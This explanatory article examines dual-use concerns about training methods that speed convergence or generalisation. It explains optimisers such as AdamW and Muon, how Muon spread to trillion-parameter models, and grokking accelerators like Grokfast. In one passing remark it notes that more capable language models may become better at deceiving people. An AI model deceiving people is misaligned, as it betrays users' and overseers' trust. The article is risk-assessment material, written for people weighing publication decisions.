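# Dual-use risks of training methods that speed convergence and generalisation

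## What makes a faster training method dual-use

Neural networks, the mathematical models behind chatbots, image classifiers and most other current artificial intelligence (AI), acquire their abilities in training. A program feeds the network many examples and adjusts the numbers inside it until its outputs fit them. A training method is a procedure for making these adjustments. Some methods let a network learn with less computation, while others help it handle new examples earlier in training or keep working when conditions change. Researchers in AI safety, the field that tries to prevent AI systems from causing serious harm, develop such methods for their own purposes. The methods are dual-use, in a somewhat unusual sense, because they can also make almost any AI system cheaper to build or more capable, including systems that nobody yet knows how to make safe.

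### A training run

A network's behaviour depends on its weights, which are adjustable numbers. The largest language models have many billions of them. Training usually starts from random weights. A language model receives a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every word that might come next. The loss is a number that measures how bad these predictions are, so a lower loss is better. It is usually the average of −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the word that actually came next. With natural logarithms, giving the right word a probability of 0.5 produces a loss of 0.69 on that word, and giving it 0.9 produces a loss of 0.11.

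Calculus then supplies the gradient, which gives for each weight the rate at which the loss would change if that weight moved slightly. The optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the weights. In its simplest form the rule reads:

new weight = old weight − *η* × gradient

Here *η*, the learning rate, sets the size of the step. AdamW, the optimiser researchers usually compare new ones against, keeps running averages of each weight's recent gradients and of their squares. It uses these averages to give each weight its own step size, and also shrinks the weights a little each time. One such update, using one batch of examples, is a training step, and a large run can take hundreds of thousands of them. The total amount of arithmetic is the run's compute, which largely determines the bill for chips and electricity.

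A network with enough weights can memorise its training data, so a low training loss proves little by itself. Developers therefore keep some examples out of training and test the network on them. Good performance on examples absent from training is called generalisation.

### Three kinds of gain

Convergence is a training run's approach to the lowest loss it will reach, and a method speeds convergence if the run reaches a given loss with fewer steps, less data or less compute. Suppose a model trained with AdamW reaches a loss of 3.0 after 10,000 steps, and a new optimiser gets it there in 7,000. If each step takes the same compute under both optimisers, the new one cuts the compute by a factor of 10,000/7,000, or about 1.4. If each of its steps takes 20 per cent more compute, the factor falls to about 1.2. A developer can train the same model with less compute or use the saved compute for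 a larger run.

Earlier generalisation concerns the delay between fitting the training data and doing well on the test data. For example, a small network can learn to add modulo 97, so that 96 + 3 gives 2, by training on half of the 9,409 possible sums. It may fit that half almost perfectly within a thousand steps and still do no better than chance on the rest. Then, after tens of thousands more steps in which the training loss hardly moves, its test accuracy climbs to nearly 100 per cent. Researchers call this delayed jump "grokking". A method that moved the jump from step 50,000 to step 5,000 would make the network generalise much earlier, but someone who watched only the training loss could miss the improvement.

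In both examples the test data come from the same source as the training data. Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is good performance on data that differ systematically from the training data. A network trained to read road signs in clear-weather photographs might get 98 per cent of new clear-weather photographs right, but only 60 per cent of photographs taken in snow. A method that raised accuracy in snow to 80 per cent would improve OOD generalisation even if clear-weather accuracy stayed the same and training became slower.

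A training method can therefore speed convergence without improving out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation, or the reverse. Faster convergence makes it cheaper for a developer to train a system of a given quality. Better OOD generalisation can make a system usable where it was previously too unreliable, which lower training costs alone would not achieve.

### Dual-use without a malicious user

"Dual-use" usually describes civilian technology with military applications. The standard worry is about information such as a recipe for a nerve agent, which someone who wants to hurt people could follow. A cautious author can try to keep it from such readers.

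Some recent work applies this sense of dual-use to alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Methods that make a model follow its operator's wishes more reliably also help an operator who wants to do harm. *Position* (2026) argues that alignment researchers are unintentionally building a toolkit for censors. It treats deliberate misuse as a real risk but rejects a halt to the research. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) also opposes giving up on alignment, and proposes that technical alignment papers include a short assessment of whether the technique makes dangerous misuse by irresponsible or malicious actors more likely.

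A faster optimiser could easily pass that kind of assessment, because it contains no dangerous content and doesn't make models more obedient to censors. Cheaper training does put capable models within reach of more people, some of them malicious, but the concern would remain even if every user meant well, because faster training also speeds up AI progress in general.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) describes the mechanism while discussing competition to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people across most intellectual work. It borrows a toy model from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith with two quantities, the capability frontier and the safety range. The capability frontier advances with AI research as a whole, while the safety range, which can be read as the level of capability that developers know how to handle, advances with technical safety research.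 Faster development leaves less time at each level of capability for people, and the AI systems of that level, to do safety research before the next level arrives.

Suppose the safety range starts *g* units ahead of the frontier and grows by *s* units a year, while the frontier grows by *c*. If *c* is larger than *s*, the frontier overtakes after *g*/(*c* − *s*) years. With the invented values *g* = 6, *c* = 3 and *s* = 2, that takes six years. A published method that raises *c* to 3.5 shortens this to four years, but if it also raises *s* to 2.5, the time goes back to six. Nobody can measure the safety range or the frontier in such units, and half a unit a year is a generous estimate of what one training method would add. The example still shows that whether a method brings the crossing forward or delays it depends on how much it helps safety research as well as how much it advances the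 frontier.

Vetting recipients helps much less with a training method than with a weapon recipe, because a respectable company that trains a better model is itself part of the pathway to harm. Assessors also won't be able to trace any single accident neatly to the method. In *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, a guide for researchers who want to judge how their work bears on catastrophic risk, Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022) draw on safety engineering to argue that in a complex system it is more useful to ask how various factors contributed to a failure than to look for one root cause. The contributing factors they list include competitive pressure and the cost of safety features, both of which a training method could affect.

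Whether faster general progress does harm is a separate question. Hendrycks and Mazeika call raw intelligence a double-edged sword because a more capable model can avoid more mistakes but also do more damage. The online textbook section *Safety and General Capabilities* gives the example of language models, whose better reasoning helps them avoid harmful answers as they grow more capable but may also make them better at deceiving people.

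### Why safety researchers work on these methods

One use of a faster training method is scientific. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) describes how the performance of large models often jumps without warning as developers put more resources into training, and how difficult it is to control a system when nobody knows what it can do. Grokking is a small example of a sudden jump, and a researcher who can make it happen earlier or later can test theories of its cause. The analogy is loose, since grokking happens within one run of a small network and the jumps in large models appear between runs of different sizes, but an experiment on modular addition costs very little. The researcher may want the speed-up only to study grokking, and not to train models faster.

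OOD generalisation has a more direct connection with safety. A chatbot may have learned from English conversations to refuse to help make a poison, but its developer also wants it to refuse when the request is in Welsh or inside a long piece of computer code. Training can never cover every such case, and a system that performs very well in ordinary conditions can still fail in unusual ones. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* describes how this happened to KataGo, a program that plays Go far better than people do. An adversarial attack, which is a deliberate search for inputs that make a system fail, exposed a flaw that let human amateurs beat it consistently. Hendrycks and Mazeika divide safety research into four areas, one of which is robustness, the ability to withstand adversaries and unusual situations.

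Faster training methods can also make safety training cheaper. Hendrycks and Mazeika observe that developers weigh costs against benefits when deciding which safety features to include, so research that lowers the cost of a feature makes them more likely to include it. If a round of safety training takes a week of expensive compute, a method that cuts it to two days may lead developers to run it before every release rather than only some. The choice of training method is also made early in a system's development, when about 75 per cent of safety-critical decisions occur, according to an estimate in a report for the US Department of Defense that Hendrycks and Mazeika cite. But few optimisers work only on safety training, and one that saves five days there may save months in the main run, where the model acquires most of its general abilities.

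Some researchers also argue that certain long-term safety problems appear only in more capable systems, so somebody must build those systems to study them. Hendrycks and Mazeika reply that many neglected safety problems can be studied now, while general capabilities already receive plenty of attention, so safety researchers can wait for the rest of the field to advance them. This reply counts against speeding up training merely to reach larger models sooner, but it counts less against studying grokking, which does not require a large model.

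### Capability externalities and differential progress

Hendrycks and Mazeika use "general capabilities" to mean abilities such as accuracy on typical tasks, reasoning on typical problems and decision-making in typical environments. The word "typical" matters because the no free lunch theorem implies that no learner beats all others across every mathematically definable task.

A capability externality is a gain in general capabilities that comes as a side effect of work aimed at safety. Hendrycks and Mazeika explain it with three models. A researcher wants to improve model A's score on some safety measure. Models B and C both reach the better score, but B has the same general capabilities as A, while C is more capable overall. B is more clearly a safety improvement, because C's extra capability may help or harm, and the safety score alone doesn't show which.

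The best-known example is fine-tuning, or further training of a finished model, to suit users' preferences. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* notes that this makes models less prone to toxic language, a common measure of safety. Users also prefer cleverer assistants, so the same process improves models' ability to reason, plan and write code. Truthfulness also combines safety with capabilities. Hendrycks and Mazeika split it into accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right) and honesty. They advise safety researchers to work on calibration and honesty, because greater accuracy advances general capabilities.

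The term "dual-use" fits faster training methods a little awkwardly. Preference tuning improves safety and capability together in one model. A faster optimiser directly improves only general capability, and safety benefits later if somebody uses the optimiser for safety training or learns something from it. The researcher's motive may make the capability gain an "externality", but it doesn't change the size of the gain. A method for out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation fits the term better, since the same training run may make both good behaviour and everything else the model does more reliable.

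The corresponding standard of success is differential progress, meaning progress in safety beyond what advances in general capabilities would have brought anyway. The idea comes from differential technological development, which Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues trace to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. In *Differential technology development* (2022), they propose that governments and funders consider the order in which technologies arrive, delaying some that increase a risk and advancing others that reduce it. Support for low-emission technologies applies similar reasoning to climate change. They offer this as one lens among several. It is demanding because people must be able to foresee a technology's effects and change its timing, though they find that both are sometimes possible.

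A method's differential safety progress is its safety gain minus the gain expected from its improvement in general capabilities. Suppose that, among ordinary models, each additional point on a test of general capabilities is associated with an extra half point on a safety test. A new method that adds 4 points of capability and 2 of safety has made no differential progress, because the capability gain alone would predict that safety gain. If it had added 5 points of safety, 3 of them would be differential. Even then, total risk might not have fallen, because the method would also have raised general capabilities by 4 points. Hendrycks and Mazeika want researchers to measure both quantities, but for this reason they recommend, as the more cautious course, that safety research avoid general capability gains altogether.

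### The questions for an assessor

Researchers who worry about advanced AI disagree about how strictly to avoid or withhold faster training methods. *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* argues that anyone who sees a substantial chance of catastrophe from AGI should demand an overwhelming case before advancing capabilities. The post quotes and disputes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who expects the incidental capability gains of safety research to be a small part of total progress. On his view, avoiding or withholding such methods gives up useful safety work for small delays.

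Much of the dispute depends on how large the effects are, which varies by method. A researcher assessing a particular method can start with the questions whose answers might make the rest unnecessary. For example, if the method is no faster than a properly tuned AdamW, there may be little worth withholding.

1. What does the method change: convergence, the moment of generalisation, OOD performance, or some mixture? And is there reason to expect transfer, that is, the method's passage from the setting where the researcher found it into the training of generally capable models?
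2. How large is the gain against a well-tuned baseline, and does it persist as models grow?
3. How much does the method improve safety beyond what the accompanying gain in general capabilities would have brought by default?
4. What would publication change? Much depends on the counterfactual delay, the time until others would have found the same method had it stayed unpublished.
5. Which parts should the researcher disclose, to whom and when, and which rules of employers, funders, conferences or states already constrain the choice?

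## Identifying a convergence gain: how faster optimisers work and how one reached large models

To test whether a method speeds convergence, an assessor trains the same network twice on the same examples, once with AdamW and once with the new method, and counts the steps each run needs to reach a chosen loss. The assessor then compares the two networks at that loss on held-out examples. If they perform about equally well, the method has only made optimisation faster. If the network trained with the new method performs better, the method has also changed how the network generalises. This distinction is less clear for large language models because they process most of their training text only once. Each batch is then new to the model, so the training loss already measures performance on unseen text of the same kind.

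Papers on optimisers rarely call this convergence and instead report sample efficiency, token efficiency (tokens are the words or parts of words that language models read as units) or wall-clock time. These measures can give different results when the new optimiser's steps take longer than AdamW's.

A real gain on a small network may never reach a large one. Muon, an optimiser from 2024, did reach large networks, and its history shows what that required.

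### How AdamW and Muon change the weights

AdamW was the default for almost all deep learning until recently, according to Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*. It treats every weight separately. For a weight *w* with gradient *g*, each step makes three changes:

*m* ← *β*₁*m* + (1 − *β*₁)*g*

*v* ← *β*₂*v* + (1 − *β*₂)*g*²

*w* ← *w* − *η* ( *m̂* / (√*v̂* + *ε*) + *λw* )

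Here *m* and *v* are the running averages of the gradient and of its square. With the common settings *β*₁ = 0.9 and *β*₂ = 0.95, they cover roughly the last 10 and 20 steps. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero: at step *t*, *m̂* is *m*/(1 − *β*₁ᵗ) and *v̂* is *v*/(1 − *β*₂ᵗ). The tiny number *ε* prevents division by zero. The last term, *λw*, shrinks the weights and is called weight decay. It is outside the fraction, so the size of the gradient doesn't affect it. *MeqMuon* (2026), a paper on a later variant of Muon, explains that AdamW adds this "decoupled" decay to the older optimiser Adam.

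The division matters most. If one weight's gradient stays at 10 and another's stays at 0.001, the fraction is about 1 for both, so both weights move by about *η* per step. If a gradient flips between +1 and −1, *m* stays near zero while *v* stays near 1, so the weight hardly moves.

Muon works on whole matrices. A hidden layer with *n* inputs and *m* outputs multiplies its input by an *m* × *n* matrix of weights, *W*, and the gradients of those weights form a matrix *G* of the same shape. At each step Muon computes:

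*M* ← *μM* + *G*

*O* ← NewtonSchulz(*M*)

*W* ← *W* − *η* ( *sO* + *λW* )

The first line accumulates momentum, a fading sum of recent gradients, with *μ* usually about 0.95. The second orthogonalises the momentum matrix. The third multiplies the result by a scale factor *s* and the learning rate, subtracts it from the weights, and applies weight decay. The earliest version had no weight decay and a simpler scale factor.

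Orthogonalising a matrix sets all its singular values to 1. Any matrix can be written as *USV*ᵀ, its singular value decomposition. The matrix takes a set of perpendicular input directions, stretches each by its own factor, and turns them into a set of perpendicular output directions. These factors are the singular values, which make up the diagonal of *S*. Setting them to 1 while keeping the directions gives *UV*ᵀ.

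Computing the decomposition at every step would take far too long, so Muon approximates the answer with the Newton–Schulz iteration. It divides *M* by the square root of the sum of its squared entries, calls the result *X*, and repeats one formula five times:

*X* ← *aX* + *b*(*XX*ᵀ)*X* + *c*(*XX*ᵀ)²*X*, with *a* = 3.4445, *b* = −4.7750, *c* = 2.0315

The formula contains only additions and matrix multiplications, which AI chips do quickly. It leaves the directions unchanged and turns each singular value *x* into *ax* + *bx*³ + *cx*⁵.

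### A two-by-two example

Suppose the momentum matrix has the rows (5.05, 4.95) and (4.95, 5.05). If both inputs rise by 1, both outputs rise by 10. If one input rises by 1 and the other falls by 1, the outputs change by only 0.1 and −0.1. The singular values are therefore 10 and 0.1. Dividing the matrix by 10.0005, the square root of the sum of its squared entries, reduces them to about 1 and 0.01. The five passes then change them as follows.

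| After pass | Larger singular value | Smaller singular value |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 0.701 | 0.034 |
| 2 | 1.114 | 0.118 |
| 3 | 0.721 | 0.400 |
| 4 | 1.090 | 1.093 |
| 5 | 0.696 | 0.699 |

Exact orthogonalisation would make both singular values 1 and turn the matrix into rows (1, 0) and (0, 1). The iteration gives about 0.70 in place of each 1, but it reduces the ratio between the two singular values from 100 to almost exactly 1. Its coefficients favour speed over accuracy: they multiply a small singular value by more than three at each pass, but leave the results between about 0.7 and 1.3. Training still works well with this inaccuracy, although *Muon in Modded NanoGPT* (Srivastava, 2025) reports that a more exact iteration later improved results further.

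By contrast, if the same matrix were the first gradient of a run, AdamW would move all four weights by the same amount, because every entry is positive. The singular values of that update are in the ratio 2 to 0, so the weak direction, in which the two inputs differ, would disappear.

To see why equal singular values might speed learning, suppose that the weights need to move by one unit in both a strong and a weak direction, that the gradient stays constant, and that any step longer than 0.1 makes training unstable. With the raw momentum matrix, the step size must be small enough that the strong direction moves by no more than 0.1 at a time. The strong direction then needs 10 steps, but the weak direction moves by only 0.001 per step and needs 1,000. After orthogonalisation, both need 10. Muon's developers observed that a few directions dominate the updates of ordinary optimisers in transformers,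 the networks behind most language models. They speculated that the rare, weak directions still matter for learning.

A weak direction may also be noise, in which case Muon amplifies the noise a hundredfold. Srivastava points out that Muon, unlike AdamW, doesn't track how noisy each part of the gradient is, though some later variants do. Equal singular values also can't be the whole explanation. In *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer*, Shen, Shi and colleagues (2026) used Muon with a constant learning rate to train a small language model on Shakespeare. The loss fell rapidly for 500 steps and then stalled at a relatively high level. They argue that an orthogonalised update stays the same size however close the weights are to a solution, so it overshoots unless the learning rate falls, and they suggest switching to AdamW late in a run. Developers have adopted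 Muon even though the theory remains unsettled.

### The speed contests

Muon came out of public contests to train neural networks quickly, in which the researcher Keller Jordan played a central part. In one contest, the aim was to train a network to 94 per cent accuracy in the least time on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. In an early note, Jordan describes his method for this contest as partly a "telescope" for finding new phenomena in training. He also mentions an unpublished optimiser, probably a forerunner of Muon, that slightly outperformed every other on CIFAR-10. He planned not to publish it until he had tried it on language models, where he expected it to fail.

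On CIFAR-10, Muon cut the record from 3.3 to 2.6 seconds on a single A100 chip. The language-model contest, the NanoGPT speedrun, uses a network with roughly 124 million weights, about the size of the smallest version of OpenAI's 2019 model GPT-2. Entrants have eight H100 chips and must reach a loss of 3.28 on held-out web text as fast as they can. The starting point took 45 minutes and 10 billion tokens, according to the contest's description as reproduced by Trendshift, a site that tracks software projects. On 15 October 2024, a switch from AdamW to Muon set a record by raising training speed by 35 per cent, cutting the time by about a quarter. The next 12 records, from seven different people, all kept Muon.

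That persistence is better evidence than a single comparison in a paper. Each step takes slightly longer with Muon than with AdamW, so if better settings had let AdamW match Muon's progress per step, any entrant could have switched back and taken the record. But the contest tests only one small model and one target loss, and its falling times reflect much more than the optimiser. The record later reached 3 minutes, a 15-fold improvement, to which the original switch to Muon contributed a factor of 1.35. Other entrants had modernised the network's architecture and used the chips better. For one three-month stretch, Dial (2025), in *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, credits 16 changes with saving roughly 28 seconds in all. Changes to Muon's own arithmetic saved only two or three of those seconds.

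### Moonshot's changes and Kimi K2

At the end of 2024, nobody had shown that Muon worked on models with more than 20 billion weights or on more than a trillion tokens. It was also unclear how to spread the Newton–Schulz iteration over a large cluster of chips. On 24 February 2025, Liu, Su and colleagues at Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer of language models, reported two changes that made Muon work at a larger scale (*Muon is Scalable for LLM Training*).

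One was weight decay. Without it, Muon was fast at first, but some weights grew so large that they risked harming the model's later performance. *AdaMuon* (2025), another paper on a variant, explains that the weights could also become too large for the 16-bit number format that large runs use to save memory.

The other change was the scale factor *s*. An orthogonalised *m* × *n* matrix has min(*m*, *n*) singular values, all equal to 1, so the squares of its entries add up to min(*m*, *n*). The root mean square (RMS) of its entries, a measure of their typical size, is therefore 1/√max(*m*, *n*). For a 1,024 × 4,096 matrix this is 1/64, or about 0.016, and larger matrices get even smaller updates. Moonshot set *s* to 0.2 × √max(*m*, *n*), which makes the RMS 0.2 for every shape. AdamW's updates are about the same size in practice, because noisy gradients partly cancel. A developer can then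 use one learning-rate schedule for both the matrices Muon handles and the remaining weights, which stay with AdamW.

Mehta, Dandekar and colleagues (2025), in *Muon*, tested the parts separately on a model with 54 million weights. The full method reached their target in 17,000 steps. It needed 25,000 without weight decay and 23,000 without the scaling, and the loss jumped suddenly seven times in the run without scaling. AdamW took 33,000. These figures call for caution because momentum without orthogonalisation needed only 22,000 steps. Plain momentum usually trains transformers worse than AdamW does, so the AdamW run may have been poorly tuned. Srivastava also found that ordinary weight decay did more harm than good in the short runs of the speed contest. The need for weight decay seems to depend on how long and how large a run is, which a small contest could not have revealed.

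With both changes in place, Liu and colleagues trained Moonlight, a model with 16 billion weights, on 5.7 trillion tokens. Moonlight is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only some of its weights, about 3 billion, for each token. Liu and colleagues claimed that Muon needed about half of AdamW's compute, although Wen and colleagues later measured much smaller gains against a carefully tuned AdamW. Liu and colleagues also released their code for running Muon across many chips, so others did not have to solve that open problem themselves.

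Moonshot ran into a new problem while developing Kimi K2, its next large model. Scores called attention logits grew too large, and this happened more often with Muon than with AdamW. These scores determine how much each token in a transformer draws on every other token. The transformer multiplies its input by one weight matrix to get "queries" and by another to get "keys", and each logit is a scaled product of a query and a key. Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi K2*, trained a test model with 53 billion weights, 9 billion of them active for each token, and saw its largest logits rapidly exceed 1,000. Logits that large often make the loss jump or the whole run fail.

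Moonshot's remedy, QK-Clip, acts after each update. An attention layer has several "heads", each with its own logits. If a head's largest logit exceeds a threshold, which Moonshot set at 100, the program shrinks that head's query and key matrices until the logit would equal the threshold. If the largest logit is 400, for example, the program halves both matrices, which would reduce the logit to a quarter of its size, or 100. Kimi K2's attention shares some of the keys between heads, so the method needs a small adjustment there. The program has already computed the logits during the ordinary step, so finding the largest takes little extra computation. Moonshot called the combination of Muon, weight decay, update scaling and clipping MuonClip.

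Kimi K2 has 1.04 trillion weights, of which about 32 billion are active for each token. Moonshot trained it on 15.5 trillion tokens with no jumps in the loss. The largest logits reached the limit of 100 early in training and settled into a normal range after about 30 per cent of the training steps. Bai and colleagues published their report on 28 July 2025, a little over nine months after Muon's first record on a model roughly 8,000 times smaller.

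### Later adoption

Moonshot's own report documents the use of Muon in Kimi K2. The evidence that other developers used it is mostly second-hand. Shen and colleagues list GLM-5, DeepSeek-V4 and Qwen3.8-Flash as models trained with Muon, and cite each developer's technical report. PyTorch, the project behind a widely used neural network library, reports that Zhipu AI confirmed using Muon in GLM-4.5 and in GLM-5, which has 744 billion weights. For DeepSeek-V4, *MeqMuon* gives the scaling constant as 0.18, where Moonshot used 0.2. If that is correct, DeepSeek adopted Moonshot's scaling rule as well as the basic idea, and adjusted it slightly. Qwen3.8-Flash is the least certain of the three cases because its only support is the list by Shen and colleagues.

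This history makes it hard to dismiss a speed-up just because it was found on a tiny model. One researcher posted the result openly in 2024, and less than a year later it was being used in trillion-parameter training. Moonshot first had to find and fix failures that had not appeared in the small runs, but it then published the fixes, so later adopters could start from a recipe that already worked at large scale.

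### Why Muon was easy to adopt

Developers can add Muon to existing code by changing a few lines, as Jordan shows in his public code repository, *Muon optimizer*. They remove the line that creates AdamW and sort the weights into two groups. Muon updates the matrices inside the network, while AdamW still updates the input and output layers and any weights that don't form matrices. The data, architecture and loss stay the same. Muon is now part of PyTorch, so many developers can try it without installing anything.

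In principle, Muon also needs little retuning. Jordan advises that someone who already has a well-tuned AdamW should need to adjust only Muon's learning rate. According to PyTorch's documentation, Muon with Moonshot's scaling can directly reuse both the learning rate and weight decay chosen for AdamW. But slides from a 2026 talk, published by the Swedish research network ELLIIT (2026), quote a colleague's complaint from autumn 2024 that Muon was very fast but "so hard to tune". Moonshot's scaling partly solved that problem a few months later. The reused settings are not necessarily the best ones, though, and Shen and colleagues still find Muon sensitive to how the learning rate falls during a run.

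Muon adds little computation per step because it processes each weight matrix once per batch, however many tokens the batch contains. For a square matrix of width *m* and a batch of *B* tokens, five passes increase the step's arithmetic by a fraction of at most about 5*m*/*B*. In the speed contest, *m* was 768 and *B* was 524,288, which gives 0.7 per cent. For the dimensions of Llama 405B, a large model from Meta, the figure is 0.5 per cent. The percentage increase in time is somewhat greater than the increase in arithmetic, and Jordan puts it below 3 per cent. Muon also uses less memory than AdamW because it stores one running value for each weight instead of two.

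Finally, Muon needs only gradients from the task, which every ordinary training run produces. The same rule worked for both photographs and text. It does assume the usual kind of weight matrices, and the refinements don't work on every architecture. *Muon Meets Mamba* (2026) tested Moonshot's type of scaling on state space models, an alternative to transformers that processes text using a running memory. The scaling made the loss slightly worse in two of three settings (from 4.043 to 4.055, and from 3.997 to 4.001) and had no reliable benefit in the third.

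An assessor can apply the same checks to a new method. Suppose a method makes a network learn modular addition ten times faster by arranging its representations of the numbers in a circle. This depends on knowing that the task is cyclical, so nobody could apply it to ordinary text. If the same speed-up came from a general change to the gradients that added 1 per cent to the computation in each step, a developer of language models could try it the same day.

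### Optimisers that did not spread

An optimiser that is easy to adopt may still go unused. Wen and colleagues describe a series of recent optimisers whose inventors claimed to train language models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW. They found that, as of September 2025, developers had not widely adopted these optimisers for real training runs, with Kimi K2 a notable exception. Companies that spend heavily on training have a strong incentive to adopt a method that halves their costs, so their reluctance suggests that many of the claimed gains were not real. Such claims often come from comparisons with a badly tuned AdamW. Wen and colleagues also found that even Muon's speedup over AdamW shrank from 1.4 times at 0.1 billion weights to 1.1 times at 1.2 billion.

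The methods Muon built on had little success for years. David Carlson and colleagues were orthogonalising gradients by 2015, but with a slower procedure and without momentum. In 2022 Mark Tuddenham and two co-authors added momentum after the orthogonalisation, but in their best set-up a well-tuned older optimiser still performed better. Muon applies momentum before the orthogonalisation and replaces the slow decomposition with a fast iteration. The 2022 results gave little reason to expect much from the approach, so a weak result can be a poor guide to how the same idea would perform after a small change.

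Such changes are becoming easier to look for. Prime Intellect, an AI company, set AI agents to work on the NanoGPT contest and released the logs of about 10,000 runs. The agents were very good at searching through optimisers and settings and at combining known methods, but they struggled to produce new ideas and needed human records to keep improving. Once an author publishes the central idea of a new optimiser, others may therefore need less skilled labour to tune it and combine it with existing methods.

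Muon's contribution to Kimi K2's capability is also hard to isolate, because Moonshot used other methods to improve the model. Its engineers calculated that using six times as many experts cut the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 1.69, which is as large as many of the gains claimed for optimisers. They also had a language model reword some of the training texts. In a test on an early version of the model, this raised accuracy on a set of factual questions from 23.8 to 28.9 per cent compared with repeating the original texts.

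Jordan and his collaborators designed Muon for speed and tested it in a setting that language model developers were following. A speed-up reported as a side result in a paper on grokking might go unnoticed for longer. But if it were released as a replacement for AdamW with short code and a credible result on language, its author's interest in safety would not make it harder to copy.

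## Identifying a generalisation gain: earlier generalisation and new conditions

To test whether a method makes a network generalise earlier, an assessor records the step in each run at which accuracy first passes a threshold, such as 95 per cent, on the training data, and the step at which it does so on the test data. Suppose these are steps 500 and 40,000 with AdamW. If a new method reaches the threshold at steps 250 and 20,000, both happen twice as fast, which looks like a convergence gain. If it does so at steps 500 and 2,000, the network memorises no sooner than before, but most of the delay between memorising and generalising has gone.

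Grokking on modular arithmetic is the usual test case because the delay before generalisation is long and a run takes minutes. A network can get the training sums right by memorising them or by learning a rule. One such rule represents each number as an angle on a circle, so adding modulo 97 means adding two angles. *Progress Measures for Grokking via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nanda et al., 2023) found a small transformer doing essentially this. *Explaining Grokking Through Circuit Efficiency* (Varma et al., 2023) argues that the rule takes longer to learn but needs smaller weights for equally confident answers. Weight decay therefore gradually favours it over memorisation.

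### Grokfast

Lee, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Grokfast*, tried to shorten the delay by treating each weight's gradients over time as a signal, much like a sound recording. One part of the signal jumps about from batch to batch, and another drifts slowly. They supposed that the fast part produces memorisation and the slow part generalisation, so they amplified the slow part. For each weight, with gradient *g*, every step computes:

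*m* ← *αm* + (1 − *α*)*g*

*g*′ ← *g* + *λm*

The optimiser then uses *g*′ in place of *g*. The running average *m* changes slowly when *α* is close to 1, and *λ* sets the strength of the amplification. Lee and colleagues recommend an *α* between 0.8 and 0.99 and a *λ* between 0.1 and 5. Their printed algorithm starts *m* at the network's initial weights, which is probably a slip, since *m* is an average of gradients. The example below starts *m* at zero, with *α* = 0.9 and *λ* = 2, and follows two weights, one with a steady gradient and one whose gradient keeps changing sign.

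| Step | Steady *g* | *m* | *g*′ | Alternating *g* | *m* | *g*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.100 | 1.200 | 1 | 0.100 | 1.200 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.190 | 1.380 | −1 | −0.010 | −1.020 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.271 | 1.542 | 1 | 0.091 | 1.182 |

If this continues, the steady gradient grows to 3, while the alternating one settles at about ±1.11. AdamW would cancel the effect of simply tripling a gradient, because it divides each weight's average gradient by the gradient's typical size. The filter matters more for a weight whose gradient has both a steady and an alternating part. If the gradient is a steady 0.1 plus swings of ±1, the filter raises the steady part to 0.3 and the swings to ±1.11. AdamW's average step for that weight then rises from about 10 to about 26 per cent of the learning rate.

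The main test was multiplication modulo 97 with a two-layer transformer. The baseline needed 39,890 steps to reach 95 per cent test accuracy, nearly 100 times as many as it needed to fit the training data. A first version of Grokfast, which averages the last 100 gradients instead of using the running average above, needed 2,940 steps, 13.6 times fewer than the baseline. Adding weight decay cut this to roughly 790 steps, 50.5 times fewer than the baseline. The claim that Grokfast speeds up grokking more than 50-fold therefore rests on both the filter and weight decay. The same setting without the filter made training unstable, so weight decay alone didn't explain the gain. Storing and averaging 100 gradients also made each step 2.4 times slower, so the speed-up in time was 20.5-fold. The running-average version needs about a fiftieth of the extra memory.

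Lee and colleagues also tried the running-average version on handwritten digits, molecules and film reviews. On the digits it shortened the delay 22-fold and raised final accuracy from 89.8 to 91.2 per cent. But these networks had to be set up specially to grok. The film-review network, for example, started from unusually large weights.

Lee and colleagues' theory is also incomplete. If only the slow part of the gradient produced generalisation, the network should train well on that part alone, but training became slow and unstable when they discarded the fast part.

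### Other ways to shorten the delay

*NeuralGrok* (Zhou, Fan and colleagues, 2025) replaces the fixed filter with a learned one. A small auxiliary network takes the gradient as input and assigns each entry a positive weight, with the weights summing to 1. The program multiplies the gradient by these weights and rescales the result to a fixed length. To train the auxiliary network, the program sets aside 2 per cent of the training data, applies the altered gradient to a copy of the main network, and measures the copy's loss on the held-out data. The auxiliary network learns to make changes that reduce the loss on examples outside the current batch.

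Zhou and colleagues compared their method with ordinary training and with both versions of Grokfast. They counted the steps to 95 per cent test accuracy:

| Task | Ordinary training | Grokfast, last gradients | Grokfast, running average | NeuralGrok |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a* + *b* (mod 97) | 1,650 | 1,780 | 1,820 | 900 |
| *a* − *b* (mod 97) | 4,330 | 2,990 | 1,340 | 1,467 |
| *a* × *b* (mod 97) | 1,280 | 1,150 | 1,400 | 918 |
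| *a*² − *b* (mod 97) | 4,820 | 3,830 | 2,730 | 1,845 |
| *ac* + *bd* − *e* (mod 7) | failed | 8,853 | failed | 1,896 |

NeuralGrok's best gain over ordinary training is 2.95 times, on subtraction. Grokfast's gains on the first four tasks range from about 0.9 to 3.2 times, far below the 50-fold gain that Lee and colleagues reported. The comparison may understate Grokfast's gains, because Zhou and colleagues kept its published settings and used one strength of weight decay for every method. Even so, ordinary training learned multiplication in 1,280 steps in their experiments, against 39,890 in Lee and colleagues' baseline, so most of the 50-fold gain seems to have depended on a very slow baseline.

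Part of NeuralGrok's advantage may likewise come from a one-line change that rescales gradients to a fixed length. Ordinary training failed on the hardest task within a million steps, but it succeeded once Zhou and colleagues added this rescaling, which NeuralGrok also uses. The step counts also leave out the compute used to train NeuralGrok's auxiliary network.

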